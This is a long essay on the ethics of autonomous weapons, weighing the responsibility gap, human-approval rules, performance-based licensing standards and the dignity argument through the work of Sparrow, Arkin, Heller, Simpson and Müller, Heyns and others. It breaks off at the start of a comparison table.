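The best-known moral argument against autonomous weapons that does not depend on their accuracy comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine correctly identifies that they want to surrender but kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

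Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they could not have predicted everything it would do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the machine into battle but did not choose the target, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to punish the commander. The machine cannot be punished, because it cannot suffer.

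Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too immature to bear the blame themselves. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why.

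Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. The most common reply is that commanders are accountable for deploying the weapon. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy it and for everything that follows. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command to assign responsibility. *Principles into Practice* recounts Deane Baker's analogy of a dog that unexpectedly attacks someone, where the owner is accountable despite not having chosen the victim.

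This reply deals with most of the cases today's weapons are likely to produce. A drone that matches shapes to a target profile could not recognise surrender, so it would bomb a surrendering column, and its commander should have known that. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues more generally that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using weapons, and does not require the weapons themselves to have intentions. It adds that a machine's records could make it easier to hold a commander to account.

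A second reply is that a weapon's makers are responsible for its design. If an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians, the engineer is clearly to blame. But Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, points out that a manufacturer's responsibility for making a weapon safe does not replace the user's responsibility for how it is used. Autonomous weapons blur this distinction because developers now make some of the targeting choices that soldiers used to make. Oimann thinks that anyone who wants to close the responsibility gap by blaming developers still has to explain how developers can be responsible for a particular attack.

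Responsibility is hard to assign when a weapon causes wrongful harm although no human acted maliciously or carelessly. According to Oimann, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would treat many of these cases as accidents. Engineers do not build every bridge to withstand a once-in-a-century storm, and if such a storm destroys one, perhaps nobody is to blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose instead that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance, like signing a blank cheque. Victims' families would then know who had taken responsibility, but that person might not deserve the blame. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests collective responsibility, and would prohibit weapons with no person in the loop while allowing some with a person on the loop.

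These replies leave a real but fairly small gap in responsibility. Wars already include deaths for which nobody deserves blame, and an occasional malfunction in a well-tested weapon is not very different. The gap would matter far more if weapons that keep learning after launch committed atrocities that no careful commander could have foreseen. Sparrow puts the autonomous weapons of 2007 in the same class as artillery that sometimes misses, so his argument gives little reason to require a person's approval each time a ship's gun shoots down a missile.

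Approval also might not close the gap. Sparrow expects it to work in the short to medium term, but notes that the problem returns if the person relies on a machine to interpret the situation. A fighter pilot might fire at an icon because a computer has labelled it hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear whether anyone can fairly blame the pilot.

Language models have made this question more pressing. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers AI agents that combine information from many sensors and reports. A commander might tell an agent that a hostage is probably in one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent could detect a little blue in footage from each of three cameras, match it to the hostage's clothes, and answer with a probability. By the time the commander gets that answer, the agent has already weighted the cameras' evidence and interpreted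 it. Davidovic argues that a person's judgement has little effect in the parts of the process where such agents operate, and that using some of them in decisions to kill is therefore unjustifiable. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Defense Department plans to use agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic says that the department's dispute with Anthropic in March helped to reveal how widely it already uses language models.

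An operator who approves an attack without being able to check it takes the blame for what is effectively a machine's decision. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame a commander in this way, and blaming a junior operator is no fairer. The responsibility argument therefore supports requiring approval only if the operator can check the attack first.

### Forever, or until the machines are good enough

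Some supporters want a person to approve each attack however good the machines become. Even if a machine were better than any soldier at telling fighters from civilians, they would use it only to advise the soldier. Others want to require approval only until tests show that the machines are reliable. Both groups could support the same treaty today, but they would disagree about whether it should allow exemptions for weapons that pass such tests.

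The second group already accepts a performance test. It differs from supporters of a performance standard mainly over whether any weapon has passed and what should happen in the meantime. Its members need to say what result would change their minds. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a weapon can be called reliable only for a certain task and a certain user. On that view, the approval requirement would be lifted separately for each kind of use. A gun might qualify for exemption on the open sea years before it qualified in a busy harbour.

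A permanent requirement for human approval needs a reason that would still hold if machines improved. Of the three jobs that Amoroso and Tamburrini give the person, catching errors is the one that better machines are most likely to make unnecessary. They reply that machines make different mistakes from people, so a machine that does better on average could still make a disastrous error that a person would have spotted. In tests designed to fool it, older image-recognition software mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. This is a good reason to combine a person with a machine, but only for as long as the pair does better than the machine alone. Having someone to blame is a more lasting reason, though only if the approver has real control. The reason that depends least on performance is that a machine should not decide whether a human being dies. But it hardly applies to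 an incoming missile with nobody inside it, so people who rely on this reason alone don't need a rule that covers every target.

Sparrow raises a practical doubt about both versions. Waiting for a person to approve an attack takes time, and the radio link to that person is an obvious target for an enemy. He argues that once one country has weapons that work without approval, every other country will have a strong incentive to build them. Even if its supporters regard the rule as permanent, countries might then abandon it in the first war in which an enemy ignores it.

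### Objections to "the loop"

Some military writers object to the term "human in the loop". An essay in the magazine Providence in November 2024 uses the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, identifies it as hostile and fires the missile. The missile later switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and calculates a course to hit it. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the decision to fire or covers only the missile's course after launch.

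A rule can easily avoid this ambiguity by specifying which decision a person must make. The human approval rule concerns the choice of target, so using an AMRAAM missile complies when the pilot has chosen the target aircraft.

The essay's deeper objection is that the phrase "human in the loop" starts with the machine's task and then looks for somewhere to put the person. It argues for deciding first what people should do in war and then asking where machines can help. The essay also points out that, contrary to a common belief about American policy, Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The only human-in-the-loop commitment the essay identifies in Defense Department policy and strategy concerns nuclear weapons.

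Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" as an alternative. They borrow from mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and lets them decide how. An autonomous weapon would likewise act within its commander's intent, so it could keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. They maintain that a chain of human responsibility always leads to the weapon's deployment.

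Human command starts with the person's task, as the *Providence* essay recommends, but it lets the machine choose the target. That makes it an alternative to the approval rule, not a clearer statement of it. The comparison with human subordinates is also weakest on responsibility, because a lieutenant given broad orders can refuse an unlawful one and can be tried for obeying it. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines.

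## The case for judging weapons by measured performance

Engineers can run an autonomous weapon through the same simulated ambush ten thousand times and count how often it shoots the wrong person, which is impossible with a human soldier in a real ambush. Supporters of a performance standard argue that if such tests show a machine causing less unlawful harm than the people it replaces, requiring a person to approve each attack leads to avoidable deaths. The dead would include civilians whom a tired or frightened soldier mistook for the enemy, and people killed because a defensive system had to wait too long for permission to fire.

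This argument depends on results, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks a machine should never kill a person, however accurate it is, and it doesn't justify using a weapon that nobody has tested.

### Arkin's criterion

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known defender of judging weapons by measured performance. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) set the goal of building robots that follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do "under comparable circumstances". *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) asked whether robots could follow those laws "as well as, or better than, our soldiers" without performing the mission less well. The difference matters because a machine that only equals soldiers might deserve permission, but it would have to outperform them before anyone could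 say that keeping soldiers in charge leads to more civilian deaths.

Arkin's most important reason is that a machine need not fire to save itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a man reach into his coat may have a second to decide whether to shoot someone who might be harmless or risk being killed. A robot could wait to see what the man pulls out, and if it was a grenade, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier. Machines also feel no fear or anger. They may get better sensors than human eyes, including radar that works through walls, and they can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. They need not share the human tendency to interpret new information to fit expectations, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report any crimes they commit.

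A drone flown by remote control also has two of these advantages. Its pilot is in no danger, so has no need to shoot first, and can use the same sensors. These are good reasons to get soldiers out of the line of fire, but they are arguments against requiring human approval only if a remote operator still judges worse than the software. The absence of anger also has limited value. Arkin's list of reasons people kill civilians in war includes ethnic cleansing and deliberate strategy, and a machine without anger would still carry out either if its owner wanted it to.

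Most of the evidence in Arkin's 2010 paper is about people. A US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, found that about 10 per cent had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a non-combatant. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. These answers are alarming, but they describe attitudes and mistreatment, so an engineer can't use them to work out the rate of wrongful killings per encounter that a robot would have to beat. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Beldon (2015), a Royal Air Force officer who favours developing these weapons, also observed that nearly two-thirds of Arkin's paper was about human failings, and that the case relied mainly on those and not on the "as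 yet unproven virtues" of machines.

Arkin (2015) recommends more caution than the argument might suggest. He would restrict the weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, and to wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. They would work alongside soldiers and have a human override. He supports a moratorium until research shows whether machines can meet the criterion, and he is "not averse to a ban" if they can't. For now, he would stop much the same weapons as the human approval rule does, but he would lift the restriction if tests showed that machines met the criterion.

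### The truck and the sickles

The legal scholars Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller think people debating autonomous weapons have compared machines with an imaginary soldier. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), they complain that critics catalogue the limits of machines and say almost nothing about the limits of people. They propose breaking each legal duty into the separate things an attacker has to recognise, then asking whether a person or a machine would recognise each one more reliably, and they sketch how this would work for the principle of distinction.

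In the first scenario, a civilian truck full of building supplies is parked where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, a truck rather than a tank, civilian rather than military, and loaded with building supplies rather than ammunition. In the second, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker must recognise that they are wearing ordinary clothes with no sign of an armed group, cutting grass rather than digging positions, and holding sickles rather than rifles.

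American soldiers in Afghanistan faced the second scenario. They mistook the women for men, because the women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, and mistook the sickles for guns. They killed one person and wounded four, all aged between six and seventeen.

Trabucco and Heller cite psychological research to explain such mistakes. Noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure, and fear of death or of failing one's comrades all make people worse at combat tasks. A tank gunner has to identify targets while operating the gun and listening to the commander, and even a small second task reduces accuracy. Gunners who expect to see the enemy are more likely to judge an unknown vehicle hostile. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

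Their most striking number is that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. This is a share of losses rather than an error rate, so it also depends on how many vehicles Iraqi forces destroyed. If Iraqi gunners had destroyed another hundred, the share would have fallen from 77 to 20 per cent without any American gunner improving.

The evidence for the machines is thinner. The two scholars rate machines as better than people at observing, unreliable at recognising objects in places like crowded cities, and worse than people at judgement. They cite a security scanner that identifies weapons on people walking through a doorway with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, but spotting weapons is much easier in a doorway than on a hillside. Some of the tasks would be impossible for both people and machines. If a tarpaulin covers the truck's cargo,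 neither a soldier nor a camera can tell cement from shells, so whoever decides needs other information or has to hold fire.

Trabucco and Heller call their analysis "impressionistic" and say that, without the research they propose, nobody can conclusively determine whether soldiers or machines would do better in either scenario. They conclude only that machines will probably outperform soldiers eventually, in at least some combat situations. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) first says that better compliance by machines is "only a matter of time", but by the end says only that it is "difficult to exclude the possibility". The evidence fits the second wording better. Heller also describes a useful experiment on whether training would correct human biases. Officers trained to defend ships against aircraft judged the threat in six simulated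 scenarios, and the experienced ones showed the same biases as the trainees.

Some critics accept that the question is open. Sparrow's later paper *Robots and Respect* concedes that none of the objections it has reviewed by then shows that autonomous weapons are inherently unable to discriminate. It then looks for a different objection, based on respect for the people attacked.

### Licensing weapons like bridges and drugs

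If the comparison can be made at all, someone has to decide what result is good enough. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, take their standard from engineering. They say every product has a tolerance level, which is how reliable it must be given its cost, its benefits, the harm if it fails and who would suffer that harm. A bridge's tolerance level might specify the heaviest lorry it must carry and the strongest earthquake it must survive.

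A weapon, like a drug, has to be judged on many results. If the accepted limit for a malaria pill is that one patient in a thousand hallucinates, a single case can't show whether the pill meets it, and a regulator needs results from a great many patients. Similarly, neither one dead farmer nor ten missions without an error would show whether a weapon had met its standard.

Simpson and Müller set two conditions, and the stricter one applies:

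- The weapon must expose civilians on the other side to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human army would.
- That risk must be as low as the technology allows.

A weapon that outperformed human soldiers would therefore still fail the standard if its makers could feasibly have made it safer. Engineers would have to build each model to the standard, governments would license it after testing it, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions it was tested for.

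An obvious complaint is that this is unfair, because the army with the machines takes its own soldiers out of danger while civilians on the other side still face some. Simpson and Müller reply with the example of a dam above a village that floods. The dam creates a new danger, because it might burst, but the villagers are better off if they are less likely to drown overall. The reply works as long as the war, like the flood, would have happened anyway.

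Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, applies similar reasoning to the choice of target. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that "meaningful human certification" should replace meaningful human control. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The weapon would separately have to be certified, through testing, as significantly better than people at finding and attacking that kind of target in similar circumstances. She would also end the policy that protects American manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, so that they share the burden of proving their weapons safe.

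Two disasters show why she wants both certificates. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had full control of their weapons, but little time and bad information. In 1999, an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. Testing the bomb would not have prevented this, since it hit the coordinates it was given.

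Cummings did not think machines were ready to choose moving or unexpected targets. In 2019, image-recognition software could fail to identify vehicles in odd positions, which are common on a battlefield. The software has improved a great deal since, so her judgement needs to be tested again. Her main example of a weapon that already outperforms people is the Tomahawk missile, which hits a mapped building more accurately than a pilot can. But people choose the building, so the human approval rule already allows the strike.

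Heller adds a reason to prefer certification. People who program and activate a weapon have time to think, while a soldier or supervisor in the middle of a battle doesn't. That is true, but the people who program it also know less about the battle. Even with a month to think, a programmer doesn't know where each lorry will be parked, which is the verification gap Sari identified. Whether the extra time makes up for the missing facts probably depends on the target, since those facts should matter little for a warship on the open sea but a lot for a pickup truck in a village.

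Zając (2024), a philosopher who opposes a ban, accepts that supporters of autonomous weapons must prove each model's compliance through realistic tests. Zając suspects that many designs will fail, especially those that rely on machine learning, and that all of them may fail for a time. The most promising candidate is a drone fighter in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Every aircraft there is military, and a pilot can surrender only by bailing out, so a drone that attacks only aircraft inside the zone could wrongly target almost no one.

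### The comparison with self-driving cars

Many people now make this argument by analogy with robotaxis. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), Schneider put it to Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. Schneider asked what the ethical objection is if drones really are better than a sleep-deprived soldier, as a Waymo might be better than a human driver. Horowitz replied that in that case the ethical arguments were "not that persuasive", provided a human remained responsible. To him, a system that hit a specific target more effectively than "the 18-year-old on their fifth cigarette" seemed a better weapon.

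The heading above this exchange uses a different baseline, the artillery shell instead of the human driver. Horowitz's own test is closer to that one, because he thinks weapons are ready when they are "as good as or better than existing weapon systems". This test is much easier to pass, since a shell can't recognise anything and lands more or less where the gun crew aimed it. A drone that looked for tanks could kill far fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage and still choose its targets less well than the 18-year-old.

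The comparison with cars is also flawed in several ways. Other drivers may be careless, but they rarely try to fool the car. Simpson and Müller expect fighters to learn quickly what camouflage works against an autonomous weapon, and some to use human shields. A weapon that passed its tests in January might therefore fail them by June, even if its software hadn't changed.

People also largely agree on what a car crash is, and police and insurers count crashes. But whether an attack was wrongful depends on who the victims were, what the attacker could have known and how much the target mattered, and the two sides in a war will usually dispute all of it.

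Robotaxis drive millions of miles on the same streets and record what happens, but autonomous attacks have left few public records. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its camera before it can record the result testers would most like to see, and the people who could say who was hit may be dead or behind enemy lines.

Robotaxis and weapons also differ politically. A city can withdraw a robotaxi's permit if its residents object, but most of the people at risk from a weapon live in another country. Simpson and Müller imagine a world like *The Wind in the Willows* in which only toads own cars and all the other animals walk. War resembles that world, and the states that own the weapons also decide whether to permit them.

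Horowitz thinks armies will demand reliable weapons anyway, since their own soldiers die when weapons don't work. This gives armies a strong incentive to avoid weapons that miss the enemy or hit their own troops, but a weaker one to avoid weapons that occasionally kill foreign civilians.

### What a test would have to count

A standard needs at least three measures, because a weapon can look good on any one of them while doing badly on the others.

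One measure of performance is the number of wrongful attacks per engagement. A wrongful attack should mean any attack on a person or object that the law protects, whether or not anyone broke the law. The law can excuse a soldier's honest mistake, so a count of violations would leave out many of the deaths that a better machine might prevent. An engagement should mean any occasion when the weapon detects a possible target, even if it doesn't fire. Otherwise the rate would leave out the times the weapon held its fire.

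Another measure is bystander deaths relative to military gain, which covers attacks on lawful targets that also kill people nearby. Armies have no common unit for military gain, so testers could at best compare similar attacks, for example by counting bystander deaths per radar destroyed in similar surroundings.

Testers must also count missed threats, the lawful targets that the weapon should have attacked and didn't. A weapon that never fires would have a perfect score on the other two measures. Arkin covers this by requiring that the mission not suffer. Trabucco and Heller suggest dealing with a machine's poor judgement by letting it attack only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. This would reduce wrongful attacks but increase missed threats, as they more or less acknowledge. Designers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how confident the software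 must be before it fires, so a single figure for "accuracy" doesn't show how often the weapon makes each kind.

### Better than whom?

Supporters of performance standards also disagree about which benchmark a machine must meet. Arkin compares it with soldiers, and Simpson and Müller with an all-human army. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the APA, requires it to match the average performance of weapons with a person in the loop, such as piloted drones. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, requires a robotic team to work faster and make fewer mistakes than the best human teams.

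Suppose, using invented numbers, that guards at a perimeter encounter 1,000 people, of whom 800 are protected civilians and 200 are enemy fighters.

| Who decides | Civilians wrongly attacked (of 800) | Fighters missed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Average soldier | 24 | 30 |
| Best-trained soldier | 8 | 16 |
| Machine alone | 12 | 10 |
| Machine proposes, person approves | 6 | 20 |

The machine alone attacks half as many civilians as the average soldier does, and it also misses fewer fighters. It attacks four more civilians than the best-trained soldier does but misses six fewer fighters. Compared with a person and machine together, it attacks twice as many civilians but misses half as many fighters.

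In the last row, the machine first selects 190 of the 200 fighters and, wrongly, 12 civilians. The person reviewing these choices then rejects six of the civilians, but also ten of the fighters. If attacking a civilian counts as *k* times as bad as missing a fighter, human approval is worthwhile when 6*k* is greater than 10, or when *k* is above about 1.7. Most people would probably set *k* above that for a lone rifleman and well below it for someone driving a truck bomb at a barracks.

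Only the comparison between the last two rows bears on the human approval rule. Evidence that a machine beats the average soldier shows that the soldier should have the machine, but not that the machine should work without the soldier. To show that requiring approval leads to more deaths, supporters need evidence that the person adds little or does harm, for example by approving all 12 mistakes or by taking so long that many more than ten threats get through. That is easy to believe for missiles arriving in seconds, but for slower targets it depends on how well people perform in this role.

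### Would the standard hold in wartime?

An army that is losing will want weapons that haven't passed their performance tests. Zając expects both manufacturers and militaries to push for lower requirements when designs fail, and thinks that keeping the requirements high may be the most important job for ethicists who work on these weapons.

The other two rules face the same pressure, as the departures from the mine treaty showed. But a performance standard can be weakened less visibly. A government has to deploy a forbidden weapon to break a ban, but it can weaken a standard by raising the permitted error rate from 1 to 3 per cent in a classified annex, or by testing on an easier range. If the standard is "as good as our soldiers", it can fall without anyone changing it. After two years of heavy losses, the average soldier may be an exhausted conscript with a few weeks of training, and a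 machine that would have failed at the start of the war could pass.

A fixed limit, agreed in peacetime, would prevent this last problem. The second of Simpson and Müller's conditions would too, because the lowest risk that technology can achieve doesn't rise when soldiers get tired. Regulators outside the army's chain of command would help, and so would the manufacturer liability that Cummings proposes in Technology and Society. But all of these depend on a government that is willing to let its own testers reject a weapon during a war.

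### Fewer errors per attack, but more attacks

A weapon can make each attack safer for civilians and still kill more of them, because an army may attack more often when attacks cost less and take less time. If soldiers make 200 attacks a month and 3 per cent are wrongful, there are six wrongful attacks. If machines cut the rate to 1 per cent but make 1,000 attacks a month, there are ten.

Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, replies in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that the side that finds and strikes targets faster achieves its aims sooner, which shortens the war and reduces casualties on both sides. This could be right, but the essay contains no measurements. In the example above, a ten-month war would have to end within six months for the machines to cause fewer wrongful attacks overall. Speed may also fail to shorten a war when both sides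 have it.

The better reply is to measure the total risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller define their first condition by the risk from all of a force's operations, so a weapon that halved the error rate but quadrupled the number of attacks would fail it. This complicates licensing, because testing a weapon cannot show how often commanders will use it. A licence would therefore need to limit the number of attacks as well as the error rate, much as the ICRC proposes for the weapons it would still allow.

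Limits of that kind can't deal with the risk that autonomous weapons might cause wars that would not otherwise have happened. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to the weapons, and thinks critics understate it. Voters in democracies turn against wars when their own soldiers die, and surveys show that support also falls when foreign civilians die, so a weapon that spared both could make war easier to start. Heller still rejects a ban on this ground, because the same argument would apply equally to most modern weapons, and because a ban would force soldiers, including those defending their own country, to take risks that machines could spare them. Zając doubts the effect is large, since governments that fear casualties have other reasons to avoid war, and governments that don't fear them would behave as before.

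Neither of them has data on autonomous weapons, and there may be none for years. But the objection undermines the dam comparison, because more accurate attacks don't benefit people whose country would otherwise have been left in peace. Simpson and Müller call the objection serious and accept that a weapon could meet both of their conditions and still be wrong to use.

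## Whether being killed by a machine is a wrong that accuracy cannot cure

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks only enemy fighters, harms fewer bystanders than soldiers would, doesn't make its owner any readier to go to war, and passes every other test a regulator can devise. Many opponents of autonomous weapons would still forbid it to select people as targets. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a law professor in Pretoria and the UN's former expert on unlawful killings, separated "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" Tests can answer only the first question. Heyns answered no to the second, and his reasoning is usually called the dignity argument.

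Campaigners also have a tactical reason to prefer this argument. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that engineers might one day fix a machine's failure to tell civilians from fighters. They also dislike that an argument about civilians implies machines may attack soldiers freely as long as no civilian gets hurt.

### The argument in steps

The dignity argument has three premises and a conclusion:

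1. Killing a person can be right only if someone who grasps what a life is worth decides that this person should die.
2. A machine grasps nothing about what a life is worth.
3. When an autonomous weapon picks out a person and fires, nobody who grasps this has made that decision about that person.
4. The killing therefore wrongs the victim, even if the victim was a lawful target and the weapon worked perfectly.

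Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) holds that respect for dignity depends on the process behind a killing, so the dignity objection would remain even if the weapons never made an error. It objects that machines cannot value life, have no compassion to restrain them, and reduce people to data points. The ICRC law blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) connects the dignity argument with Kant's idea that nobody should treat human beings as mere objects.

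The point about compassion is partly a prediction about results. Heyns describes two barriers to an attack by a soldier: the law must allow it, and a human being must also think it warranted. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber, but he escorted it to safety instead. A machine removes the second barrier. Engineers could partly replace it by making a weapon hold its fire more often than the law requires. That would spare some people, but nobody would have considered whether to spare the ones it killed.

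Critics mostly attack the claim that nobody made the decision, pointing out that somebody switched the weapon on. Heyns replies that this person decided in advance and in the abstract, like a legislature that makes the death penalty mandatory for a certain crime. Human rights lawyers widely reject such laws because a judge should consider the actual defendant. In a 2018 ethics paper that Heller quotes, the ICRC similarly suggested that someone who activates a weapon against a general type of target does not intend each specific attack.

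The premise about who may kill also needs support, and Heyns takes some of it from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that people can't delegate a power they don't have. If they have no authority to kill without thinking about it, they can't pass that authority to a machine.

### Whose loss it is

The complaint that a machine wrongs the person it kills is often mixed up with the complaint that the people who used to make the decision lose something when they stop. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest post on the ICRC's blog, objects that whoever authorises the weapon never has to "look the killing in the eye". Heyns adds that citizens on the side using the weapons lose the chance to act as moral agents, and that people who no longer do the killing may also stop learning from it.

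These may be real losses, but they can't count for much against lives. A government could hardly ask foreign villagers to accept more deaths so that its own soldiers keep a proper sense of what killing means. To override a gain in accuracy, the argument must show that being killed by a machine wrongs the victim, because others may not simply trade away a person's rights for a benefit.

Some philosophers share the unease but stop short of that conclusion. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* argues that sending non-conscious machines to attack conscious beings undermines norms that matter to us, but does not necessarily violate anyone's dignity. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* concedes that the strongest form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just an officer's means of killing, whether its use shows disrespect is largely a matter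 of convention.

Conventions can matter a great deal, as shown by how people react when soldiers mistreat enemy corpses. But conventions also change, and people who grow up among robotaxis may see no special insult in a robot weapon. Convention is therefore a weak basis for a ban meant to be permanent.

### Shells, mines and hatred

Like an autonomous weapon, a shell cannot understand what a life is worth. Heller's examples from human warfare include bombs dropped from 25,000 feet on people the crew never see, and barrage fire, which fills an area with shells without aiming at anyone. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back. In "signature strikes", the United States used drones to attack groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern.

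Supporters of the dignity argument can easily accept the comparison with anti-personnel mines, since most countries have banned those. The comparison with artillery is harder for them to accept, because almost nobody wants to ban it. Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that soldiers who fire into an area still understand what it means to kill, even if they don't know whom they will hit. That is true, but the commander who activates an autonomous weapon understands this too. The commander does leave more undecided, since the weapon may search a whole valley until evening, while a gunner shells one hillside now. This looks like a difference of degree, and it supports tight limits on time and area better than it supports an absolute ban.

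*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* sets a test for the objection, which is that opponents would need to find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always offends dignity. They haven't agreed on one. Amanda Sharkey (2018) accepts that the weapons can offend dignity in several ways, but notes that other weapons do too, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. The test is a little too strict. Something can be wrong even if other common things are wrong in the same way, and a consistent opponent could say that armies should give up barrage fire too. But that opponent would be condemning much of ordinary warfare, which few governments at the treaty talks would do.

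A soldier who kills out of hatred may understand exactly what the victim is losing and want to take it, so understanding alone can't make a killing respectful. The killer must also give the victim's life some weight, and plenty of soldiers don't. Heller cites a drone pilot who called remote combat "like a video game", and notes that most soldiers in a firefight are thinking about their own survival. Heyns accepts that some people lack the right attitude, but says a machine can never have it. But a victim gains little from a hateful soldier's ability to feel otherwise.

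Heller also suggests that many victims would prefer the machine, because a precise shot to the head is better than burning or slowly bleeding to death. Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* similarly asks whether precise weapons that kill at once might reduce the indignity of death in war. But this preference concerns the wound, and a remotely controlled gun could inflict the same wound after a person had chosen the target. A targeted fighter would also usually be better off if the weapon missed. Nearby civilians have the most to gain from accuracy, so the dignity claim, which is made mainly on behalf of fighters, has to be weighed against the lives of bystanders.

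Some critics doubt the idea of dignity itself. Defense One (2015) called it vague and pointed out that people trade dignity for security whenever they let airport staff search them. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) called it distinctly Western and noted that China's submissions to the UN talks repeated essentially all of the ICRC's objections except this one. Heyns's article answers the charge of Western bias well, noting that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly protects dignity, whereas the European Convention on Human Rights does not list it as a right.

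*The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection* also observes that the violation would often be invisible, since the people attacked could not tell who or what had chosen the target. This matters less than it seems, because someone who secretly reads your letters wrongs you even if you never find out.

### The idealised soldier

Heller thinks critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and reliably does what he meant to do. He groups the moral objections into four claims: that only humans can make moral judgements, suffer for having killed, risk their own lives, and kill with dignity. He thinks each depends on a romantic picture of war, in which soldiers meet face to face and consider what they are about to do. If killing were right only when the killer took a risk, for example, almost all modern long-range warfare would be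 wrong.

Schwarz and Renic replied to Heller in May 2025 in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, which had published his article. They say that no criticism of autonomous weapons they know of depends on soldiers being good, or even mostly good. They argue that people made the law of war for flawed human beings who nevertheless understand what death is, and not for machines, however accurate. They also accuse Heller of idealising the machines. His accuracy figure for the security scanner, for instance, comes from a company's promotional video.

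The reply deals well with the charge of romanticism. Someone who judges poorly can still be the right person to decide, which is why a defendant might reasonably insist on a jury even if a machine made fewer mistakes. But Schwarz and Renic don't really explain why the understanding has to be present at each attack and not just when a commander activates the weapon.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that his critics never explain why machines with no idea of life's value would make war more violent. He calls his own view a prediction that evidence could refute, and promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines prove unable to follow the law better than soldiers. He says his critics' position is not falsifiable.

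That complaint is an odd one to make about a moral principle, since no experiment could refute the belief that torture is wrong either. Heller himself admits in his original article that there is "no way to rebut" people who accept the premises of the dignity argument. He is more convincing when he says that Schwarz and Renic waver between refusing to compare people with machines, which is a dignity argument, and predicting that the machines will do worse, which is not.

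### How far the argument reaches

The answer depends on which wrong is meant. One argument is that a killing is wrong if nobody who understands death decided that this person should die. The other is that it is wrong to let software treat a person as a set of data to match. Human Rights Watch uses both arguments, but they lead to different conclusions.

| Case | Wrong if nobody who understands death chose the victim | Wrong if software treats the victim as data |
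|---|---|---|
| A sentry gun fires at whoever crosses a line | Yes | Yes |
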